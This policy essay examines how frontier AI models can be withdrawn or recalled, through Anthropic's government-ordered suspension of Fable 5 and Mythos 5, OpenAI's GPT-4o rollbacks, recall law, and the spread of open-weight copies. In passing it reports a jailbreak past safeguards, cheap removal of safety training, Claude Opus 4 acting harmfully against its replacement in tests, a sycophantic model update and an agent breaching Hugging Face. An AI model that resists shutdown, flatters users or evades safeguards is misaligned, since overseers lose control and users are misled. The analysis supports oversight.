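Most technologies are not passively safe. Airliners depend on maintenance and inspection, and authorities ground them when they find a fault, but few people regard that as a reason not to fly. In June 2026 Amodei called for regulation of frontier AI modelled on aviation, under which a model's release would be "blocked or reversed" if the model failed to meet high safety standards.

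Repository rules are stricter because the waste will outlast any supervision, whereas a company can reasonably promise to supervise a hosted model for a year or two. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release.

This is a good reply for a model that the developer runs briefly and watches closely. It fails for open weights, which people can keep indefinitely, and it weakens as institutions come to depend on a hosted model. The repository rule may therefore be most useful as a test for steps that give up control. Before publishing weights, a developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without monitoring or withdrawal.

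Özcan and colleagues make a similar proposal, though they don't draw on nuclear repositories. They want developers to open models in tiers, and only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. They also report that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor the models afterwards.

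#### Incapability and alignment

A developer could try to meet the test by arguing that the model cannot do serious harm, whoever runs it (an incapability case), or that it would not do so even if it could and nobody was watching (an alignment case). Either argument would depend on properties of the model itself, as passive safety depends on rock and seals.

Incapability is the closer match, because a weak model needs no supervision to remain weak, though users may be able to make it more capable by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Anthropic made a narrow argument of this kind about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. That supports the claim that the jailbreak added little danger. The argument does not extend to the underlying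 model, whose unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks is the reason for the safeguards. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

An alignment case is hard to make for both open-weight and hosted models. People who have the weights can remove safety training at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken it by accident without standard tests detecting the change. For hosted models, the evidence is mixed. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred ethical ways of arguing against its replacement, but resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario offered no other option. A model that acted this way outside a test might interfere with attempts to switch it off during a withdrawal, a problem that does not arise with buried waste, even when the waste is hard to retrieve.

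The official assessment of Fable 5 that Anthropic reports is narrower than either case. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the new classifier and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence that the model is safe while Anthropic operates those safeguards, but not that it would be safe without them.

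There is also no agreed way to judge a stronger claim. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe enough to publish. Outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, and one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

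## Withdrawing a hosted model, and who may order it

A hosted model can do without passive safety only while someone is able and willing to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which Anthropic was able but unwilling to do. The episode is the clearest evidence so far of how well a withdrawal works and how unsettled the rules for ordering one are.

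### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the directive took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

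#### Why the government acted

The Commerce Department gave no details of its concern in the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has given the fullest account of the government's reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him at length. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considered the weakness serious and called the export control a reluctant last resort.

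A US official gave Axios a different reason. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official argued that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Better safeguards would address Sacks's complaint, but they would not by themselves make the government's systems harder to attack. The government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic improved the safeguards, which fits Sacks's account better, although officials may also have used the time to harden their systems.

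#### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the weakness gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly.

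Anthropic's main objection was that if one narrow weakness justified a withdrawal, nobody could release a new frontier model, because every model probably has such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A company with a product to sell is not the best judge of whether a weakness in it is minor. But Anthropic later reported that government testers had found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. That report makes the ban harder to explain, because the testers work for the department that imposed it.

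Commentators mostly objected to the method. Transformer wrote that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this decision was arbitrary, followed no agreed threshold and came only after customers had started using the model. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, called it "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others blamed Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said a company that calls its product a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

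#### What it cost customers

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the total harm from the shutdown. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. This claim comes from a litigant and covers only one firm. The think tank CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

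The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model might find a tool had stopped working, even if all their staff were American. These companies would also have to check whether a replacement model complied with their contracts and internal rules.

Still, Fable 5 had been public for only three days and the older Claude models kept running, so most customers probably lost an improvement they had barely begun to use.

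#### How the models came back

The return was more selective than the withdrawal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included over 100 companies and federal agencies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few and easy to identify.

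The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported method but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company said it would try to reduce these errors.

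### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

OpenAI has withdrawn models on its own initiative. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

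OpenAI described the repair in a post the following week. The problem was clear after two days of wide use. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The second case is the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5. OpenAI removed the old model from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days in response to protests. It gave two weeks' notice before finally retiring the model on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then, which is still hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

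Customers got OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o by complaining. OpenAI had not removed the model to stop it doing harm, so it had little reason to resist them. A developer that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would face the same complaints, and might also lose customers to a rival.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Speed | Return | What users had meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
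| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About a day | None | The previous version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Immediate | Within days, for paying users | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | After two weeks' notice | None | Newer OpenAI models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Within hours | From 26 June, in stages | Older Claude models |

These cases show that a developer has the technical means to withdraw a hosted model from millions of people within hours and restore it later. No one can retrieve the waste at Asse II nearly that quickly.

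But these withdrawals were easy because users could turn to another good model, often from the same company. A model that did work no rival or older model could do would be much harder to give up. Fable 5 was also very new. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) noticed the same about two earlier shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, before many other products came to rely on either. They feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as dependence grew.

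None of the withdrawals followed a catastrophe. OpenAI's flattering update may have harmed some vulnerable users, but Anthropic knew of no harm from the weakness in Fable 5. We can only guess how a developer and a government would behave after a model had killed people or crippled a power grid. They might act faster, but at least some of the damage would already be done.

### Who can order a withdrawal now

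| Who | Under what | Can they force a withdrawal? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own policies and contracts | Yes, from its own service | Available now |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes, from the EU market | Available since 2 August 2026 |
| US Commerce Department | Export control law | It did in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | In force |
| US agencies | The 2026 voluntary framework | Not formally | Operating, but secret |
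| California | Its 2025 frontier AI law | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | The RAISE Act | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US homeland security secretary | AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after a serious incident | A bill, still in committee in late November |

#### Developers

A developer can stop its own service without anyone's permission unless it has agreed otherwise by contract. The US government wants such contracts for military customers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, quoted by Just Security, directs national security agencies to prevent companies from disabling, without federal knowledge and approval, AI systems that service members depend on for their missions. Just Security points out that a week later the same government made Anthropic impose this kind of cutoff on allied governments.

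The memorandum is reasonable from a commander's point of view, since a supplier's decision should not disable a weapon in the middle of an operation. But for some of the most dangerous uses, the developer could no longer stop a model unilaterally, even if the developer were the first to notice a fault.

#### The European Commission

Under the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test the model, and accept binding commitments instead of ordering a measure.

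This is the clearest legal power now in force to withdraw a model, because legislators wrote it for that purpose. It covers only the EU, and a provider could fairly easily comply for the EU alone, because a user's location is much simpler to check than their nationality.

#### US export controls

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

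The legal difficulty is whether letting someone use a hosted model exports anything, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreigner's use of the model inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" controlled technology, and that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a hosted model's answers. The article finds this a considerable stretch, because the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as released source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the code.

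One provision the department cited also concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to every foreigner. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access. Its members presumably doubted that existing law went that far. Rasser still described the question as unsettled in late July, after the government had lifted the controls.

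Even if the power is lawful, it is an odd way to withdraw a dangerous model. The order covered foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. Transformer believes the government knew this and wanted the model off the market for everyone. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers learn to do this, a similar order might leave a model available to every American user, including any who meant to misuse it.

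#### The voluntary framework and the states

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed national security agencies to create a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities and a framework under which developers could volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

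Formally, the framework gives nobody the power to withdraw a model, but developers know about the export controls. Two weeks after the ban on Fable 5, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after the government approved in July. The framework also apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If so, the government is exempting the models it could not withdraw after release.

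California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's will impose similar duties. Neither law lets an official order a model out of service. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Congress may limit the states further. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties in areas such as incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but had not published new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

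### A procedure fixed in advance

French law sets out who must review Cigéo's pilot phase, and in what order, more than thirty years before the review. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had not agreed on what kind of finding would justify withdrawing a model, who would check that finding, or what would be enough to bring the model back. The result fits the NEA working group's warning that reversals ordered on the spot can look arbitrary.

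#### The 2023 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed such a procedure three years earlier, when few people had written about what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for an incident, monitor for it, respond, and then repair the system and learn from what happened. Their main contribution was a list of possible responses, from restricting a few users to shutting the model down completely. A developer could:

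- block particular users, or keep access only for an approved list;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- filter its answers or remove a feature;
- forbid risky uses, such as in self-driving cars;
- withdraw the model, and if necessary keep it out of service until independent reviewers approve its return.

They also wanted developers to write these measures into customers' contracts and arrange backups for customers whose services protect lives. They limited the proposal to models whose developer still controls access, because they considered most of these restrictions unenforceable on open models.

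One of their fictional cases resembles what happened in June 2026. Attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them, and the developer withdraws the model at once. It considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. In the real case, the developer thought the danger was much smaller, and the government made the decision.

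Parts of the proposal have since become practice. OpenAI made a graded response with GPT-4o, first quickly changing the model's instructions and then fully restoring the old version. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of users and added a filter to address the reported weakness in Fable 5. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. The scale would score how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of weakness, but has not said what score would lead it to withdraw a model.

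A withdrawn model can still return without independent approval. No one used the intermediate responses when the government acted in June. A developer can block a group of users only if it can identify them, and Anthropic could not identify which users were foreigners.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, give a formal reason to want more than an off switch. They study groups of AI agents that work together, and say that such a group stays reversible only while its supervisor has at least one intervention J that meets two conditions:

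Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of some prohibited effect, and u is the minimum amount of useful service that must continue. A total shutdown meets any limit on risk but fails any service requirement above zero. The June withdrawal stopped everything, so it proved very little by this standard. The definition is demanding, however, and a supervisor with only an off switch is still much better placed than one with no means of control.

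#### Two designs for a law

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create an independent agency with similar graduated remedies. A narrow weakness would call for a repair and monitoring, and a moderate one for tighter limits on access. If people could get past the safeguards on a very dangerous ability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. For an acute threat, it would complete an emergency review in 72 hours, order a temporary remedy, and publish a written finding within 30 days. The government would still bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

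Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough to assess a frontier model because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against tests it had already run before release. That seems feasible for a report like Amazon's, though Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing that report. This approach would work less well for harms that build up slowly and that nobody tested for.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, takes its language from the 2023 proposal. Under the bill, the homeland security secretary would consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", including moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the secretary could order a shutdown, and developers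 that did not comply would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would not have covered the June case. It defines a serious incident as one in which a system resists shutdown, hides its abilities from its monitors, escapes its developer's control, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A report that someone had found a way past the safeguards would not qualify. The bill also covers a developer only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exclude a model released in June 2026, unless officials counted all the Claude models as one technology. The secretary could, however, change the definitions by rule.

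The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it either. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and applies to systems offered to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

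### Stopping on less evidence than restarting

Han and Boyle argue that stopping a system should require less evidence than restarting it. In an emergency, officials may know enough to justify a brief, narrow stop but far too little to show that the system is safe. As a starting point for debate, they therefore propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Restrictions approved in advance for a specified risk would take effect immediately, and reviewers would examine them afterwards. Restoring the system would require new evidence and independent approval.

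The invented example of a hosted model helps to explain the asymmetry. Withdrawing a harmful model there saves 40 units. Suppose that withdrawing a benign one for good loses the whole 8 units it would have produced. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, withdrawal is worthwhile when:

40p > 8(1 − p)

This is true when p is above one in six. Above that threshold, a regulator should stop the model even if it is probably benign, and should let it return only when at least five-sixths sure that it is benign. If a mistaken stop lasted only a few weeks and cost 1 unit, while a justified stop still saved 40, the threshold would fall to one in 41.

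Not every alarming report should be enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic says every safeguard the industry now uses has narrow weaknesses, so a report of one more barely changes the probability that a model will do serious harm. The calculation supports acting on a small probability of serious harm, but somebody still has to estimate that probability.

#### If the official has other motives

The calculation also assumes that whoever gives the order counts everyone's losses. An official who gains from hurting a company would want to stop its model even if the model were certain to be safe, and a low standard of evidence makes that motive easier to hide.

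In June there were grounds to suspect that the export ban was a punishment, though no proof. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, and Anthropic challenged this in court. According to Rozenshtein, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export ban, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the ban may have been legitimate and that another government might have done something similar.

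The Center worries more about how presidents could come to abuse the power. A president could secretly block one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election.

A ban can also bring concessions even if it lasts less than three weeks. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. These commitments may all be good for safety, and some continue earlier work.

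#### Who lets the model back

Separating the power to withdraw a model from the power to restore it would not prevent this kind of misuse, and could make it worse. If a model may return only after new evidence and independent approval, a withdrawal ordered out of spite is as hard to undo as one ordered for good reason. In June the Commerce Department held both powers. It imposed the ban, its own researchers tested the new safeguards, and it lifted the ban.

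The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would go to the secretary who gave the order and would not suspend it. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for restarting the model, so a model could stay off by default.

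Rasser's plan has the opposite default, since an order lapses unless the government proves its case in time. This conflicts with Han and Boyle's proposal only if the same rule has to apply for the whole length of an order. A law could let officials stop a model quickly on limited evidence, but make the order expire after 30 days unless an independent body confirmed the danger. If the body confirmed it, the model would stay out of service until the developer showed that it had fixed the problem.

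Such a law would work only if the independent body could finish in time. Rasser would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tested Fable 5's safeguards. The center has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million since 2024. If the center were overwhelmed or short of money, the deadline would pass and a dangerous model would return to service without anyone having decided it was safe.

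## Why copied weights cannot be retrieved

A law of that kind can stop a model only while the developer and its cloud partners hold every copy of the weights. Repository operators hardly have to think about this condition. The NEA working group observed that buried waste stays recoverable because the repository confines it to a limited volume, so a crew that digs in the right place will find it. Once strangers have a model's weights, the copies are no longer confined to a known place from which they could all be retrieved.

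When a crew removes a waste package from a disposal cell, it leaves a gap, and the operator can check its records to see how many packages remain. Copying a file of model weights is easy and leaves the original in place. A government could therefore delete one copy or seize a thousand and still not know whether others remain. People may also have altered their copies so that they no longer match the original.

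In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which took about a day. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two cases. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using those copies or passing them on.

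Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous as it decays, but a published model can become more capable as people find better ways to use it. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and more time to reason can together raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it only with the techniques that exist at the time.

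### How a model's abilities spread

Open release is the simplest route, since everyone who downloads the file can make further copies.

A developer can also lose control of a model's weights through theft. Because the original file stays in place, the developer may learn of the theft only when someone uses or publishes the copy. If the thief keeps the copy secret, fewer people have the model than after an open release, but the developer still can't get it back.

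People also modify the weights they download by training them further, compressing them or merging them with another model's, and every derivative would still work if the developer deleted the original. By August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Most of these are probably harmless adaptations for particular tasks, but Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

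Even if a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Withdrawing the hosted model prevents the rival from collecting more answers, but the rival keeps those it already has and any model it has trained on them.

Finally, a rival may develop the same ability independently. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models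 with safeguards.

Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But even if GLM-5.3's safeguards are stronger than the comparison suggests, Anthropic could not have removed this kind of ability from the world by deleting every copy of Mythos Preview.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much a withdrawal can achieve therefore depends partly on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, it counts back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo,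 was 177 days behind.

Such figures depend on when they are calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other general estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can handle. But popular tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

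The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with closed ones and found it four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The two studies used different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

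In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo matched the overall score Claude Fable 5 had on its release on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher. This suggests that even if the June ban on Fable 5 had been permanent, anyone could have downloaded a model with a better overall score within five months, or one with about the same score from Amazon, whose researchers had found the weakness that led to the ban. However, overall scores are weak evidence of how much a model can help with cyberattacks, which were the reason for the ban.

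### What the lag does to a withdrawal

Other models did not lag behind Fable 5 in the specific behaviour that prompted the order. Anthropic found that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the reported exploit and, in several cases, identify the same software flaws. The shutdown of Fable 5 worked technically, but an attacker could have got the exploit from another model.

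But the finding covers only one reported technique, not everything the underlying model could do. A withdrawal is more useful when it removes an ability that is hard to get elsewhere.

#### The invented example with a rival

In the invented example of a developer choosing between hosting and open release, withdrawing a harmful hosted model prevented 40 units of harm. Suppose that this harm would have built up evenly over two years, and that six months after the withdrawal a rival publishes an equally harmful model, which people use instead. The withdrawal then prevents only 10 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if its drawbacks amount to less than 10 units, rather than 40.

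Hosting the model first is still the better choice, although its value falls from 6.2 to 4.55, compared with 4 for open release. If the model is benign, the rival's open model will be benign too (by assumption), and it will provide the benefits of openness after six months. The developer who hosts a benign model therefore goes without those benefits only for the first quarter of the period, and loses 0.5 units instead of 2. Without this correction, hosting would be worth 3.2 and would seem worse than open release.

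The rival reduces the advantage of hosting from 2.2 to 0.55 but doesn't reverse it, because a short lag shrinks both the harm that withdrawal can prevent and the benefits that open release can add. With a three-month lag, the advantage would be about 0.28. Losses that don't shrink with the lag can still make open release better. This happens if withdrawing a harmful model causes a loss of more than 5.5 units, compared with 22 without a rival.

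#### Using the time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. If defenders in the example could use the six months to prevent half of the later harm, the withdrawal would save 25 units instead of 10. How people use the lag could therefore matter more than extending it by a few months.

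Some evidence suggests that defenders can use such a period well. According to Fasano and colleagues, vetted partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. For this to happen, Anthropic had to restrict the model without withdrawing it from everyone, because a total shutdown, like the one in June, also prevents defenders from using it.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. There was also a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, and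 cites a report that emergency responders were strained. But some disclosures come from defenders, so the wave does not show how much harm open-weight models caused.

### Remedies for released weights

Several techniques might make an open release easier to reverse, or less dangerous if it can't be reversed. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that none of them can guarantee safety, but that several could reduce the risk, especially in combination.

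#### Delayed and partial release

A developer can host a model for a while before publishing its weights. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro over a network and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is enough to find some faults, but the delay has quasi-option value only if bad news could lead the developer to cancel the release. Announcing the date in advance weakens the arrangement because, unlike a hold point, it makes release the default.

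Some technical designs would let users run part of a model themselves while the developer could still withdraw the model. The developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, and shutting down the server would stop the rest from working. Casper and colleagues report that users of a text model would have to wait for the server at every step, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Nobody knows how much a developer would have to withhold to make reconstruction impractical.

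Another idea is to lock a model to particular secure chips. A third is to publish it in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Casper and colleagues expect both to be useful only in niche cases. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but frontier models are far larger.

#### Safeguards that survive modification

Filters outside a model offer little protection once people have its weights, because they can switch the filters off. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is only slightly better. AISI says people can undo current protective training in minutes with dozens of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when other researchers tested them, though developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands.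 Even thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In a study by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile retraining than defences added after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering therefore resembles a solid waste form even more closely than refusal training does, because an attacker has to put the knowledge back in rather than just remove a restraint.

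Filtering training data has limits, however. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They also describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a suitable textbook. Filtering may be hardest to apply in cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps attackers is hard to separate from the knowledge defenders need.

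Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described testing what happens when people tamper with the weights, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

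#### Tracing and removing copies

Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, and researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another. Both methods could help build the inventory that a recall would need. But compressing, retraining or merging a model can erase the mark, and mapping the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Neither method finds a copy on a private computer. AISI compares tracing to fingerprinting, which seems right, since a fingerprint can help show who is responsible for a harm but doesn't prevent it.

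Sites that host models can also take them down. AISI thinks this can slow the spread even though it can't reverse the release, but sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find all the models that break their existing rules. AISI also suggests that the developer offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version. Ordinary users might well switch, but someone who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to.

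Licences have a similar weakness. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users adapted Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but Meta could not switch off the copies.

#### Control of the hardware

A copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it, and large models need expensive chips, most of which are in data centres that governments can find and regulate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Hardware is the part of an open-weight deployment most like buried waste, because it is physical and fairly concentrated.

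Computing power limits how widely people can use a model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity. If governments required cloud companies to refuse to run a particular model, anyone with a copy would have trouble serving it to millions of people. But the cloud companies would have to recognise the model, which brings back the problem of tracing altered copies. The United States and China would probably both have to take part.

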